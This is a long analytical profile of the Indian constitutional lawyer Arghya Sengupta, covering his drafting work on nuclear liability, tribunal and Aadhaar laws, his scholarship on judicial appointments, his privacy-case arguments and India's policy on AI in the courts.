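# Arghya Sengupta: legal scholar and founder of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy

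## Legal education, Oxford and the founding of Vidhi

Arghya Sengupta is an Indian constitutional lawyer. In 2013 he founded the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy (Vidhi), a not-for-profit think tank in New Delhi, where he is research director. Vidhi studies law and helps governments write it. The Indian government's legislative department typically drafts bills, but Vidhi has worked on the text of statutes about bankruptcy, nuclear power and Aadhaar, the national identity number. Agarwal and Rautray (2018) judged in an Economic Times profile, *From net neutrality to IBC & Aadhaar*, that Vidhi had done more to frame major legislation than perhaps any other Indian legal think tank.

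Sengupta graduated in 2008 from the National Law School of India University in Bangalore, first in a class of 80, according to his CV. He went to Oxford the same year on a Rhodes scholarship and completed the Bachelor of Civil Law, a postgraduate degree, with distinction at Balliol College in 2009. He had specialised in arbitration and commercial law, but his MPhil at Balliol (2009–10) and DPhil at St Catherine's College (2010–14) were both on India's senior judges. From 2011 to 2013 he also lectured at Pembroke College in administrative law, the law on how public bodies may use their powers.

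### The nuclear liability bill of 2010

Vidhi grew out of the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Bill, which Manmohan Singh's government introduced in May 2010, partly to bring American reactor makers into India after the two countries' nuclear deal. Under the bill, as summarised in PRS Legislative Research's *The Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Bill, 2010*, a plant's operator would compensate victims up to Rs 500 crore (5 billion rupees), whether or not it was at fault. The central government would pay for damage above that, up to 300 million Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account.

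When a parliamentary standing committee asked for public comments on the bill, Sengupta and three other young Indian lawyers, Shivprasad Swaminathan, Sanhita Ambast and Prashant Reddy, responded from three continents as the Pre-Legislative Briefing Service. According to *Tender Loving Counsel*, a profile of the group in the magazine Open, they submitted two reports free of charge, and the committee then called them to New Delhi to give evidence in person. Their main report examined whether the bill was constitutional. According to its abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Pre Legislative Briefing Service* (2010), the courts might strike down some provisions, and others were too ambiguous to leave alone. The group told Open that they cared most about whether the body hearing victims' claims would be independent of the government, and about how much victims would get and from whom.

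Their second report, the Pre-Legislative Briefing Service's *Addendum to A Briefing Document on the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (2010), dealt mainly with clause 17, on the operator's "right of recourse". Under a rule called legal channelling, treaties on nuclear liability make the operator the only party that victims can sue, whoever caused the accident. Victims then need not work out who was at fault, and suppliers need not buy insurance for a risk that the operator has already insured. But a supplier whose defective part wrecks a reactor owes the victims nothing. Recourse softens this slightly by letting the operator recover the money from someone else after paying the victims. The treaties allow this only where a written contract provides for it or where an individual meant to cause the damage.

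Clause 17 had versions of both grounds, and clause 17(b) added a third, which covered a wilful act or gross negligence by the supplier. Official amendments that reached the committee in June 2010 deleted 17(b), but the reaction was so fierce that the government quickly restored it, according to Open's *SHANTI Bill*, published fifteen years later. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) explained that the Department of Atomic Energy itself stood to gain from any law that moved part of the liability to suppliers, because it expected to be the sole operator of India's plants for some time.

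The four lawyers considered the grounds taken from the treaties weak, because suppliers rarely agree to a contract that exposes them and intent to cause nuclear damage is extremely hard to prove. In practice, suppliers would be liable, if at all, through 17(b). That clause followed the ordinary legal principle that whoever does harm through fault should pay for it, and it would probably make suppliers take more care. But it also meant paying to insure the same risk twice, and it made it harder to join the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC), a 1997 treaty that backs national compensation with an international fund. The lawyers did not take a side in the addendum. They asked the committee to make the government produce evidence on insurance costs before the clause became law.

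The Pre-Legislative Briefing Service also pointed out a gap that public debate had largely overlooked. An operator can recover only what it has paid, so a supplier would pay at most Rs 500 crore even if its gross negligence had caused the whole disaster, and taxpayers would pay the rest. The Service therefore recommended that the committee explore a limited right of recourse for the government.

Parliament passed the Act in August 2010 with a broader version of 17(b). Under the text in Indian Kanoon's *Section 17 in The Civil Liability For Nuclear Damage Act, 2010* (2010), the operator could recover where the accident resulted from an act of the supplier or its employee, including the supply of equipment with "patent or latent defects" or of sub-standard services. This version dropped the words "gross negligence". A latent defect is one that a reasonable inspection would miss, so a supplier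 might now have to pay for a flaw even if nobody had been careless. Section 17 also gave the right of recourse only to the operator, not to the government. On this clause, at least, the law did not follow the addendum.

It is hard to establish how much of the group's work became law. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's own history says that the committee and the government accepted many of the suggestions and that these are now law. In 2018 Sengupta made a narrower claim, telling Agarwal and Rautray that the Department of Atomic Energy had later asked for help with some sections and that "we drafted 17 sections and of those, two became law". The two accounts are compatible, since a suggestion can shape a law without supplying its wording. Sengupta's claim is easier to check in principle, but neither account identifies the provisions.

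### From section 17 to the SHANTI Act

The government soon tried to reduce the liability that Parliament had created. Rule 24 of the 2011 liability rules limited how much an operator could recover from a supplier and how long it had to do so. Sengupta called the rule flawed in principle and in policy, according to Law and Other Things' *Nuclear liability in India*. In *A dangerous recourse?*, Sengupta and Ambast (2012) then assessed section 17 and Rule 24 against the Constitution, Supreme Court precedent and foreign law, and proposed reforms meant to keep the supply of nuclear energy safe and affordable.

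By 2015 he had a firmer view of section 17(b) than the one in the addendum. In *Operationalising India's Nuclear Agreements*, Sengupta, Sen and colleagues (2015) conceded that the section would put India in breach of the CSC once India ratified the treaty, but they found the section justifiable and wanted Parliament to leave it unchanged. They suggested that India could instead enter a reservation to the treaty or seek an exemption on the principle that the polluter pays. They considered Rule 24 unlawful because a rule made under an Act cannot take away a right that the Act confers. They did want Parliament to amend section 46, which left victims free to sue suppliers under other laws, with no limit on the sum. The report seems intended to give foreign suppliers some certainty while still holding them liable.

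It did not settle the matter. Insurers would not underwrite the liability, and no American company built a reactor in India under the 2010 Act, according to an article in Open that welcomed the end of section 17(b). The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act of 2025 ended that section. It replaced both the 2010 Act and the Atomic Energy Act of 1962, and it lets private Indian companies apply for licences to build and run nuclear plants. Sengupta lists it among the laws he helped the Department of Atomic Energy draft.

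The SHANTI Act did what the 2015 report had advised against on supplier liability. Section 16 keeps recourse where a contract provides for it or where someone intended the damage, but drops the supplier clause. Section 81 bars the civil courts from matters that the Act's own authorities can decide. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* reads this as also closing the route to other lawsuits that section 46 had left open. Oak and Budhwar (2026), in *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework*, describe the result as bringing India into line with the CSC. The Act also returns to the grounds for recourse that Sengupta and his friends had dismissed in 2010 as unlikely to work in practice. If they were right, a supplier of defective equipment now faces very little risk of liability under Indian law unless it accepts that risk in a contract.

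None of this proves that Sengupta changed his mind. His CV lists his assistance to the department, but not which sections he worked on or what he thought of them, and the government made the decision to drop section 17(b). Years earlier, he had told Agarwal and Rautray that people who opposed laws Vidhi had worked on mostly opposed the concept, and that Vidhi "didn't come up with the concept". That distinction is harder to maintain in the nuclear case than in most, because he had published a view on the concept and the Act did the opposite.

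The Act's critics focused on who would pay. Manish Tewari, an MP from the opposition Congress party, told Joy, in *SHANTI Bill new nuke law shields suppliers from disaster liability*, that the 2010 clause came from a cross-party consensus and that it made no sense to drop it just as private companies were coming in. Down To Earth's *India's SHANTI Nuclear Bill triggers fears of safety, liability dilution* noted that the overall limit of 300 million SDRs, about Rs 3,900 crore, had not changed since 2010 despite inflation and the Fukushima disaster. The central government takes over liability beyond an operator's cap, which is Rs 3,000 crore for large plants, so taxpayers underwrite the worst accidents while the companies keep the profits of ordinary years. Congress also accused the government of pushing the bill through to please Washington. The Week's *SHANTI Bill or Trump Act* (2025) reported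 that the party pointed to American legislation that referred to aligning India's liability rules with international norms.

The procedure also drew complaints. The government introduced the bill on 15 December 2025, and both houses had passed it by 18 December. IMPRI's *Reforming the SHANTI Act* argued that a parliamentary committee should have examined it first. The paper also described the ruling party's position as somewhat ironic, since the BJP had been among the parties that forced the disputed provisions on the Congress-led government in 2010. Sengupta and three other unknown lawyers had been able to enter the argument because a committee called for comments, an opportunity the SHANTI Bill did not offer.

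The Act's meaning is still unsettled. A group led by the former civil servant EAS Sarma has asked the Supreme Court to review the liability caps and the exemption of suppliers (Roy, *Courts can override liability caps under SHANTI Act for nuclear accidents*). On 17 August 2026 the court asked the government whether the Act prevents judges from awarding fair compensation, and whether the way the nuclear regulator's members are chosen creates a conflict of interest. The Chief Justice remarked that a cap on operators does not stop a court from awarding more, according to The Pioneer's *Nuclear liability cap* (2026). Larger awards would help victims but would not by themselves make suppliers pay. In July the government told Parliament that it had granted no private licences because the rules were unfinished (Webindia123, *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted*, 2026). Draft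 rules on operators' insurance followed in August (Jacob, *SHANTI Act draft rules set operator liability, financial safeguards*, 2026).

### From student group to think tank

The nuclear reports led to more work. Between 2010 and 2012 Sengupta took on eight projects, some at the government's request, including work on bills on judicial accountability, torture and public procurement. In 2011 he helped Ashok Ganguly, a member of Parliament and former chairman of Hindustan Lever, with research on "policy paralysis". Ganguly introduced him to potential funders for a permanent organisation and later became its first chairman. *Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy*, a recruitment notice on Law and Other Things, announced that the Pre-Legislative Briefing Service had taken that name and would become a full-time institution in New Delhi from November 2013.

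Sengupta, then 28, left Pembroke College in October of that year. His co-founders were Alok Prasanna Kumar, Debanshu Mukherjee and Dhvani Mehta, who had also taken the BCL at Oxford. None of his three partners from 2010 is on Vidhi's list of founders. *Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy* (2013), a profile from the newspaper Mint, named a draft bill against superstition for the state of Karnataka as Vidhi's first job, while Agarwal and Rautray named the finance ministry's procurement bill. They credit Sumit Bose, then finance secretary and later Vidhi's chairman, with bringing in the procurement assignment.

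Vidhi works for public bodies, and the ministry or department that wants a law usually engages it directly, without going through the law ministry. Sengupta insists that Vidhi only assists and does not draft laws, but its involvement varies. It gives some clients research and comments, while for others its lawyers write the text together with the officials. A senior bureaucrat told Agarwal and Rautray, anonymously, that Vidhi often refused to include officials' suggestions because they would not survive in court. A minister, also anonymous, said Vidhi appealed to the government because it offered "comfort as well as secrecy". Both accounts can be true, and both make it difficult for an outsider to tell which parts of a statute are Vidhi's.

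The 2015 nuclear report set out the standards Vidhi applies to laws. A law should be constitutional, clear, consistent with other laws, compliant with India's treaties and in line with best practice abroad. These standards mostly concern how well a law is made, so a government can meet them with a policy that Vidhi would not have chosen.

More than half of Vidhi's work in 2018 was uncommissioned research, on subjects from Delhi's air to euthanasia, and some of it led to government assignments. Vidhi's favoured example is bankruptcy reform. It claims to have started the process, and it then helped the government design, write and implement the Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code of 2016. Its work on the nuclear bill had followed the same path on a smaller scale, from an unsolicited report to a request from the department. Government fees cover only the cost of commissioned work, so the rest of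 Vidhi's money comes from Indian donors, some of whom have brought it criticism over conflicts of interest.

One such assignment concerned net neutrality. In 2015 India was debating whether internet providers could charge less, or nothing, for access to favoured websites. Facebook's Free Basics programme, which offered a selection of sites free, depended on the outcome. Vidhi helped the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India with research and drafting for the Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016, which banned such pricing, and Facebook called the programme off. Agarwal and Rautray give Vidhi much of the credit, which seems generous because the decision was the regulator's. Still, Vidhi's service is turning contested principles into workable rules, and Sengupta described this job as its most rewarding.

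An undated page by the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy lists 37 statutes that it helped governments draft and 88 government projects for which it provided research. Sengupta's 2026 CV gives the number of assignments as more than 390. The CV does not define an assignment, and one statute could easily involve several, so this figure can't be read as a number of laws.

Sengupta himself has also served on law reform committees. One government committee on arbitration recommended an overhaul of how India resolves international commercial disputes and disputes with foreign investors. Another reviewed the Specific Relief Act of 1963, which governs when a court can order someone to carry out a contract instead of paying damages, and Parliament enacted its recommendations in a 2018 amendment. He also served on a sub-committee for the Law Commission of India, which advises the government on legal reform.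 The sub-committee recommended repealing 288 obsolete laws.

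## His work on judges and the courts

Sengupta's academic work is mainly on India's higher judiciary, the Supreme Court and the High Courts. *The supreme ideal* (Antony, 2020), a newspaper review of his book on these courts, reports that the case of Justice P. D. Dinakaran drew him to the law in 2009. A panel of senior judges had recommended Dinakaran for the Supreme Court despite consistently adverse reports about him. Sengupta already had a law degree by then, so the case more likely explains why he left commercial law that year and went to Oxford to study judges.

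### How judges came to choose judges

Under the Constitution, the President appoints senior judges on the advice of ministers and after consulting the Chief Justice of India. Its drafters gave ministers the leading role because ministers answer to the public, and required consultation with the Chief Justice as a check on political favouritism. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, said this did not give the Chief Justice a veto, because that would put too much power in one person's hands.

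This arrangement came under strain in the 1970s, when Indira Gandhi's government wanted judges who shared its political philosophy and passed over three senior judges to install a Chief Justice it preferred. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that the government could still make the final decision, provided it consulted fully and gave reasons for rejecting the Chief Justice's advice. Many lawyers thought this too weak. In 1993 a bench of nine judges largely overruled the decision and held that the judiciary's opinion must prevail. The Chief Justice would form that opinion with the most senior judges, a group known as the collegium. A 1998 ruling set the collegium at the Chief Justice and four colleagues for Supreme Court appointments, and the Chief Justice and two for the High Courts. The government can send a name back, but it must make the appointment if the collegium insists.

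In *Judicial Independence and the Appointment of Judges to the Higher Judiciary* (2011), Sengupta gave examples of what he thought had gone wrong under the collegium system. In 2008 the Prime Minister's Office objected to the promotion of three judges over more senior colleagues, and the collegium disregarded the objection. A Chief Justice made a Madras High Court judge permanent despite adverse reports and without consulting the collegium. When lawyers challenged this, the Supreme Court applied its ruling only to future cases. Sengupta added that judges had told him anonymously of bias and impropriety inside the collegium. Readers cannot check these accounts, which was part of his complaint, since the system kept no public record to test them against.

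### Independence and accountability

In the 2011 article, Sengupta starts by asking what judicial independence is for. He imagines a detached observer who knows nothing about a private dispute and has to say what the judge should do. She would want the judge to be impartial, so he should have no tie to either party, and neither should be able to influence or threaten him. He should also sit in public, hear both sides fully and give valid reasons. Sengupta classes the first two conditions as independence and the rest as accountability, because the rest expose the judge to checks by the public and by higher courts.

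On this view, both values serve impartial judging, and more independence is not always better. A judge who ignored precedent would literally be more independent, but nobody would want that. So Sengupta thinks we should ask how independent a court is and whether that is the right amount.

Sengupta then considers cases in which the state is a party. Here the judge has a tie to a litigant, since the executive appoints judges and the legislature can remove them. Drawing on Montesquieu and the American Federalist Papers, he argues that such ties can be useful. Judges who can strike down laws may abuse that power if nobody checks it, and lose the public confidence that makes their rulings effective. He wants an "inter-institutional equilibrium", in which judges and ministers check each other when a judge is appointed.

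He found little of this in the 1993 judgment. The majority assumed that moving the power of appointment from ministers to judges would protect independence, although the Attorney General had cited countries where judges appointed by the executive remain independent. The majority then cut the government's role so far that the government could no longer check the collegium. They also paid much more attention to who should appoint judges than to how they should do it.

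This seems to me a good argument against treating any role for ministers as a threat, but it is less useful for deciding how large that role should be. Sengupta wrote that the right balance depends on a country's political and constitutional setting, and India's included a government that had tried to pick sympathetic judges.

His doctoral thesis, *Independence and accountability of the Indian higher judiciary* (Sengupta, 2014), applied the same idea to the rest of a judge's career, examining appointments, transfers between High Courts, impeachment and jobs after retirement. He concluded that the processes for appointments and transfers were indefensible in constitutional law and that impeachment was too slow to work. He thought the many retired judges in government-appointed posts showed that the institution had been designed with too little care. He argued that "an effective judiciary"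 needs both independence and accountability, which other writers often saw as conflicting. *Judicial Accountability: A Taxonomy*, an article in the journal Public Law in the same year, dealt with accountability, a term the 2011 article had used narrowly to mean answering for one's decisions.

Cambridge University Press published Sengupta's thesis in 2019 as *Independence and Accountability of the Indian Higher Judiciary*. In it, he proposed that judges wait three years after retirement before taking a government post, because the hope of one could influence their judgments. He also wanted to raise the retirement age from 65 to 70. An appendix lists the judges who had taken government-appointed posts after retirement. In 2018, he and Ritwika Sharma had edited a volume of essays on Supreme Court appointments.

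Antony admired the book but doubted the cooling-off period. A judge who has to wait three years may find private arbitration more lucrative and never return to public work, and retired civil servants would readily take the vacant tribunal seats. He also found Sengupta's alternative to the collegium a little complex and noted that it might require amending the Constitution. The objection about tribunals is serious because many of these posts need someone with judicial experience. A later retirement age would partly answer it by keeping judges on the bench longer.

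### The NJAC case

Parliament tried to replace the collegium in 2014. A constitutional amendment and an accompanying Act created the National Judicial Appointments Commission (NJAC), with six members: the Chief Justice, the next two most senior judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons". The Prime Minister, the Chief Justice and the leader of the opposition would choose the eminent persons. Any two members could block a candidate, so the judges could veto an appointment but not make one on their own.

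In October 2015 a bench of five Supreme Court judges struck down the amendment and the Act by four votes to one, and the collegium returned. The majority relied on the basic structure doctrine, which dates from the Kesavananda Bharati case of 1973 and allows Parliament to amend the Constitution but not to damage or destroy its essential features. It held that judicial independence was such a feature and required judges to have primacy in appointments. The NJAC ended that primacy, since the law minister and one eminent person could together block a candidate whom all three judges supported.

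The dissenting judge, Jasti Chelameswar, thought the Constitution ruled out only dominance by the executive. According to Scroll.in, he reasoned that there are many ways to prevent that, including both the collegium and the NJAC.

Sengupta criticised the NJAC judgment after arguing the case for the Union government, which lost. His *Judicial Primacy and the Basic Structure* (2015) appeared about six weeks after the ruling, and the Law Quarterly Review published a second article in 2016. He also debated the judgment with the constitutional scholar Sudhir Krishnaswamy on the blog Law and Other Things, in its *Online Symposium on NJAC Judgment-I*. The blog introduced him as the founder of an independent think tank that assists government, and did not mention his role in the case. He told readers that he had been in court on all 31 days of the main hearing, but did not say whom he represented.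 In his favour, he had published the core of his argument in 2011, well before the NJAC existed.

His main objection was that the Court had protected one basic feature, judicial independence, but neglected another, checks and balances. He thought the NJAC provided better checks and balances than the collegium, and that the Court should have weighed this gain against any loss of independence. He preferred Chelameswar's two-step test, in which a court first asks whether an amendment harms a basic feature, and then whether the harm is bad enough to abrogate the basic structure as a whole. He warned that without the second step, lawyers would routinely add a basic structure claim to most constitutional petitions.

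He also read the majority's decision differently from most people. On his reading, the judges had protected mandatory consultation with the Chief Justice, understood as the collegium, rather than making judicial primacy part of the basic structure. That put a piece of the Constitution's text beyond amendment, which would be a plain error because Kesavananda Bharati allows Parliament to amend any text. Chandrachud (2015), in *Debating the NJAC Judgment of the Supreme Court of India*, took the majority to mean that judicial primacy was the only or the best way to secure independence, and called that "a serious error". *Upholding judicial supremacy in India*, a peer-reviewed article, found no support for judicial primacy in the constitutional text or the drafters' debates, and no explanation of why it should be unamendable. Both works support Sengupta's conclusion that the majority erred, without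 relying on his more unusual reading.

The best defence of the judgment rests on precedent. Krishnaswamy called the ruling "legally unremarkable", both in the symposium and in Seminar's *The surprising hullabaloo over the NJAC judgment*. A nine-judge bench had tied judicial independence to the collegium's primacy in 1993, and a five-judge bench cannot overrule it. Parliament's near-unanimity did not help the government, because the basic structure doctrine exists to restrain large majorities. Some critics saw judges protecting their own power. Krishnaswamy replied that this charge would be stronger if the Indian state pampered its courts, which are in disrepair. But he too thought the Court was overzealous about its independence and unclear about which basic feature was at stake.

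Precedent can explain why the five judges ruled as they did, but Sengupta disagreed with the precedent itself, and the Court could have referred the question to a larger bench. He had faulted the 1993 judges for settling who appoints judges but neglecting the process, and the NJAC he defended had a similar flaw. The amendment did not say what made a person eminent, yet two such people could block any appointment.

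### The Tribunals Reforms Act

Tribunals hear disputes such as those over tax, company law and the environment, many of which once went to the ordinary courts. The government is often a party, so tribunals are a good test of Sengupta's ideas about independence. According to his CV, Sengupta helped the finance ministry draft the Tribunals Reforms Act, 2021, which "abolished defunct tribunals and standardised service conditions".

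The dispute was over members' service conditions. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that members should serve for five years and that a selection committee should send the government one name per vacancy. A 2021 ordinance instead set four-year terms and a minimum age of 50, and the Court struck down those provisions that July. Weeks later, Parliament put the same provisions into the Act. The Act also required the committee to send two names for each post, which left the final choice to the government.

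On 19 November 2025 the Court struck down sections 3 to 7, which covered appointment, removal, terms of office, reappointment and pay. Supreme Court Observer's *Validity of Tribunals Reforms Act, 2021* summarises the reasons. The judges found that several provisions were copied word for word from the ordinance, and held that re-enacting them in a new law did not make them valid. The government argued that courts cannot tell Parliament what to enact. Chief Justice B. R. Gavai agreed, but said that reviewing a law is different from dictating one. The government had also called judicial independence and the separation of powers "abstract principles". The Court answered that tribunals do work that courts used to do, so its earlier rulings on independence set practical tests that a tribunal law had to pass.

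Sengupta's own test supports the same conclusion, at least on terms of office. His detached observer did not want a party to be able to influence the judge, and a tribunal member on a short term who hopes the government will reappoint him is exposed to that influence. The appointment process is harder to assess, because the Chief Justice or another Supreme Court judge chaired the selection committee, and Sengupta has always accepted some role for the executive.

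His CV does not list the sections he worked on, and the ministry and Parliament were responsible for the policy. But the service conditions make up half of his one-line description of the Act, and by 2021 anyone drafting those sections knew what the Court had ruled. The sections failed Vidhi's first standard for a law, that it should be constitutional.

The Court also ordered the government to set up a National Tribunals Commission within four months. In August 2026, Parliament passed a bill that sets up the commission and repeals the 2021 Act. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Reforming India's Tribunal System* (2026), the commission will have three members with judicial backgrounds and two experts in fields such as finance or administration. Its selection committees will include a government official but give the judicial chair a casting vote. They will recommend one name per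 vacancy, with one more for a waiting list, and members will serve for five years. This arrangement is closer to the equilibrium Sengupta described in 2011 than the Act he helped to draft, though judges will have the greater say.

### Technology and AI in the courts

Sengupta also sat on the sub-committee that drew up the vision for the third phase of e-Courts, the national programme to computerise the judiciary. The programme's first phase had put computers into 14,249 lower courts by 2015. The government approved Phase III in 2023 to create a single technology platform for the judiciary, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *India* (2025). Plans include AI tools for scheduling, filing, translation and legal research. The institute put the courts' backlog at more than 50 million cases.

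In April 2021 the Chief Justice, S. A. Bobde, released a strategy paper on AI in the courts. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy names six authors: Ameen Jauhar, Vaidehi Misra and Sengupta from Vidhi, Partha P. Chakrabarti and Saptarishi Ghosh from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur, and Kripabandhu Ghosh from a science institute in Kolkata. TCG CREST's *Launch of strategy paper on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* records that Vidhi prepared the paper jointly with a legal research institute at TCG CREST. This joint work makes it hard to tell which ideas were Sengupta's.

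The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Responsible AI for the Indian Justice System* mainly recommended that courts adopt AI in stages. According to the centre's summary, courts would begin with narrow tools for administrative jobs such as scheduling, and use what they learned to build tools that help judges decide cases. The paper also called for a governing charter, open judicial data and a larger Supreme Court AI committee. One of its examples was compensation for road accidents, where tribunals rarely have to interpret the law. ThePrint's *Using AI tools in judicial process can improve justice delivery* reported that a tool could gather the documents and help the judge work out who should pay and how much.

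The authors also warned that AI trained on past decisions could repeat the biases in those decisions, and that overworked judges might accept its suggestions without thinking. Over time, the law could stagnate if machines kept reproducing old answers, and the judiciary's role as a check on the government could change.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court of India's AI committee published a draft of the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* for public comment. The draft shares much with the 2021 paper, including human control, explainable systems and protection against bias, but these ideas are so common in AI policy that the overlap does not show that the paper influenced the draft. It allows AI for transcription, translation, research and case management, with prior approval and human supervision. It bans using AI to score people for flight risk, reoffending, bail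 or credibility, and bars judges from basing a decision on AI output alone.

The paper divides tools into two generations, but under the draft, courts would approve each system separately, with a faster route for administrative tools that resemble ones already in use. It is unclear whether the draft would allow the road accident tool. A judge could treat its output as advice, but the draft also forbids using AI for "dispute-outcome prediction", and an estimate of who owes what looks a lot like a prediction.

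The draft does less to prevent careless reliance on AI than the paper's warning would suggest. It requires officers to take reasonable care to verify AI output, but the officer responsible, who is the one short of time, can skip verification by recording reasons in writing.

The draft also raises Sengupta's older question of who checks the judges. A new Apex Body would set standards for every court in the country. Six of its members would be serving judges, and the Chief Justice of India would nominate nearly everyone else. The executive would have one seat, for an official from the electronics and IT ministry. One of the Chief Justice's nominees would come from an "institution of repute", which might be a think tank such as Vidhi. Think tank fellows would also have places in a research centre that advises the body.

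The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, which had brought both the 1993 case and the challenge to the NJAC, urged caution about using AI in the courts, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026). The Supreme Court's AI rules were still a draft in late November, according to a Hindi report by Jagran (2026) on AI in Indian courts. By then the Kerala High Court had made an AI transcription tool compulsory for recording witness statements across the state.

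## Aadhaar, privacy and the data protection law

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues to residents after recording their fingerprints and iris scans. UIDAI issued the first numbers in 2010, years before any statute authorised the scheme. K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged the scheme in the Supreme Court in 2012, and others joined him. Sengupta was involved first as a drafter, then also as an advocate and a member of a government committee, and he held all three roles in the summer of 2017.

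### The Aadhaar Act and the tax case

According to his CV, Sengupta worked with UIDAI on the Aadhaar Act, 2016, from 2015 to 2019. The Act gave the scheme a legal basis and let the government demand an Aadhaar number from people claiming subsidies and benefits. It also, according to the CV, protected the privacy of Aadhaar numbers for the first time. The Act forbade anyone to share fingerprints and iris scans, but at first a court could hear a criminal complaint only if UIDAI brought it. A resident whose data leaked from UIDAI's own systems therefore depended on UIDAI to complain. Parliament let individuals complain in 2019, after the Supreme Court called for the change.

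The Act entitled residents to an Aadhaar number but did not require everyone to have one. In 2017 Parliament amended the income tax law so that taxpayers had to quote an Aadhaar number on their returns. If they did not link it to their tax number, the tax number would become invalid. Binoy Viswam, a communist politician from Kerala, and others argued that Parliament could not make Aadhaar compulsory in one statute after leaving it voluntary in another.

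Sengupta argued for the Union government, which won most of the case in June 2017. Two judges held that the laws served different purposes, so Aadhaar could be optional in general and compulsory for tax. They let people without Aadhaar keep their tax numbers for the time being and left the privacy objection to a larger bench. Sengupta had helped write a voluntary scheme and then defended making it compulsory for taxpayers. This was not inconsistent, since an advocate argues his client's case, but it put him firmly on the government's side before the privacy question was heard.

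### The argument against a right to privacy

The petitioners faced two adverse precedents. Benches of eight judges in 1954 and six in 1962 had said that the Constitution contained no right to privacy. Smaller benches had since recognised one many times, but they could not overrule the larger ones. In July 2017 the Court convened nine judges to settle the matter.

Sengupta spoke on 2 August, the last day, for the state of Haryana and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI). Agarwal and Rautray report that the government's top lawyers asked him to appear. Others on his side argued that the Constitution's drafters had rejected a right to privacy, or that the idea was too vague to be a right. Sengupta argued that privacy has no content apart from liberty. Bar and Bench's *Right to Privacy Supreme Court Reserves Judgment* quotes him as calling it "nothing but liberty interest".

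According to SCC Online (2017), which reported the hearing live, Sengupta argued that a right to be let alone obliges everyone else to stay away, but a court cannot tell from it what the person is then free to do. He said nobody has a right to take drugs at home, however private the home may be. He added that American courts now decide cases on abortion and same-sex relationships on the basis of liberty rather than privacy.

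Justice Rohinton Nariman (2017), in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India*, summarised the test that Sengupta wanted instead. A court would ask whether a law affects a liberty, whether that liberty is "personal liberty" or another kind that the Constitution protects, and whether the state has a legitimate competing interest. Sengupta thought the existing case law on liberty was enough for this.

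He also wanted the Court to stay out of data protection. One of the main principles of data protection is purpose limitation, under which a body that collects data for one purpose may not use it for another. He considered this a matter of contract, unsuited to a constitution. He argued that disputes over data between individuals and companies were very complex and that only a comprehensive statute could deal with them.

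The argument is neat, but it does little to help people like the Aadhaar petitioners. If the state copied a patient's hospital records into a database and did nothing more with them, she could still speak, travel and choose her doctor. She would struggle to name the liberty she had lost, although most people would say the state had wronged her. A statute could protect her, but Parliament could repeal it, and in this dispute the government held the data.

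Justice D. Y. Chandrachud asked the petitioners what privacy would add to the Constitution if it was only a part of liberty. Arvind Datar, who represented them, said that if privacy was part of a fundamental right, it must be fundamental too.

On 24 August 2017 the nine judges held unanimously that the Constitution protects privacy (Tomlinson 2017, *Case Law, India*). Their six opinions ran to 547 pages. Chandrachud wrote for four judges and the other five wrote separately, so no single opinion had a majority (Bhandari 2017, *An Analysis of Puttaswamy*).

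Nariman answered the charge of vagueness by dividing privacy into three kinds, which concern a person's body, personal information and fundamental choices. He tied each to particular articles of the Constitution. He rejected the petitioners' claim that liberty and privacy are interchangeable, and the government side's claim that the Constitution recognises only liberty. Privacy of personal information would cover the patient in the database, since it gives people control over who receives that information.

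His reply on American law is weaker. He cited *United States v. Jones* (2012) as proof that the US Supreme Court still protects privacy. But that case was about a GPS tracker that police had attached to a car, and the majority decided it mainly as a trespass on property. Sengupta's point was about abortion and same-sex relationships.

Justice S. A. Bobde (2017), in *Justice K S Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India*, answered the Attorney General's objection that privacy was at most a common law right, which people enforce against each other in the ordinary courts. He held that privacy could be both a common law right and a constitutional one. The content is the same, but a victim brings a constitutional claim against the state and an ordinary one against a private wrongdoer. This reasoning also weakens Sengupta's case. If the two claims are separate, the complexity of regulating companies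 is no reason to deny people a right against the government. Bobde added that equality is also hard to define, yet nobody denies that it can be a right.

Sengupta lost, though the Court accepted part of his approach. Nariman wrote that privacy "can only be developed on a case to case basis", with different tests for different kinds of intrusion. He also congratulated Sengupta and another lawyer, Gopal Sankaranarayanan, on their forceful submissions. The Quint's *Is Right to Privacy a Fundamental Right?* (2017) described their arguments as more nuanced than those of the rest of their side.

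In September 2018 a five-judge Supreme Court bench upheld most of the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one, finding that it limited the new right to privacy no more than its purpose justified. The judges struck down the part that let private companies demand Aadhaar under a contract.

### Court, committee and donors

On 31 July 2017 the government set up the Srikrishna Committee, an expert committee on data protection chaired by the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna, with Sengupta as a member. The government's lawyer Tushar Mehta then told the Court about the committee while arguing that privacy should be left to legislation, and Sengupta addressed the nine judges on 2 August. One critic later told The Quint that the government had created the committee to persuade the judges that they need not rule. The timing fits that claim, though India needed a data protection law anyway. Sengupta's CV says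 the committee drafted the law "pursuant to the judgment", but the government had set it up more than three weeks before the judgment.

Sanjay Hegde, a senior Supreme Court advocate, told Agarwal and Rautray in January 2018 that he saw "credibility issues" when Sengupta argued for Aadhaar in court while sitting on the committee. A general data protection law would have to cover UIDAI as well as private companies, so Sengupta was helping to set limits on a project whose statute he had helped to draft, while UIDAI was still his client.

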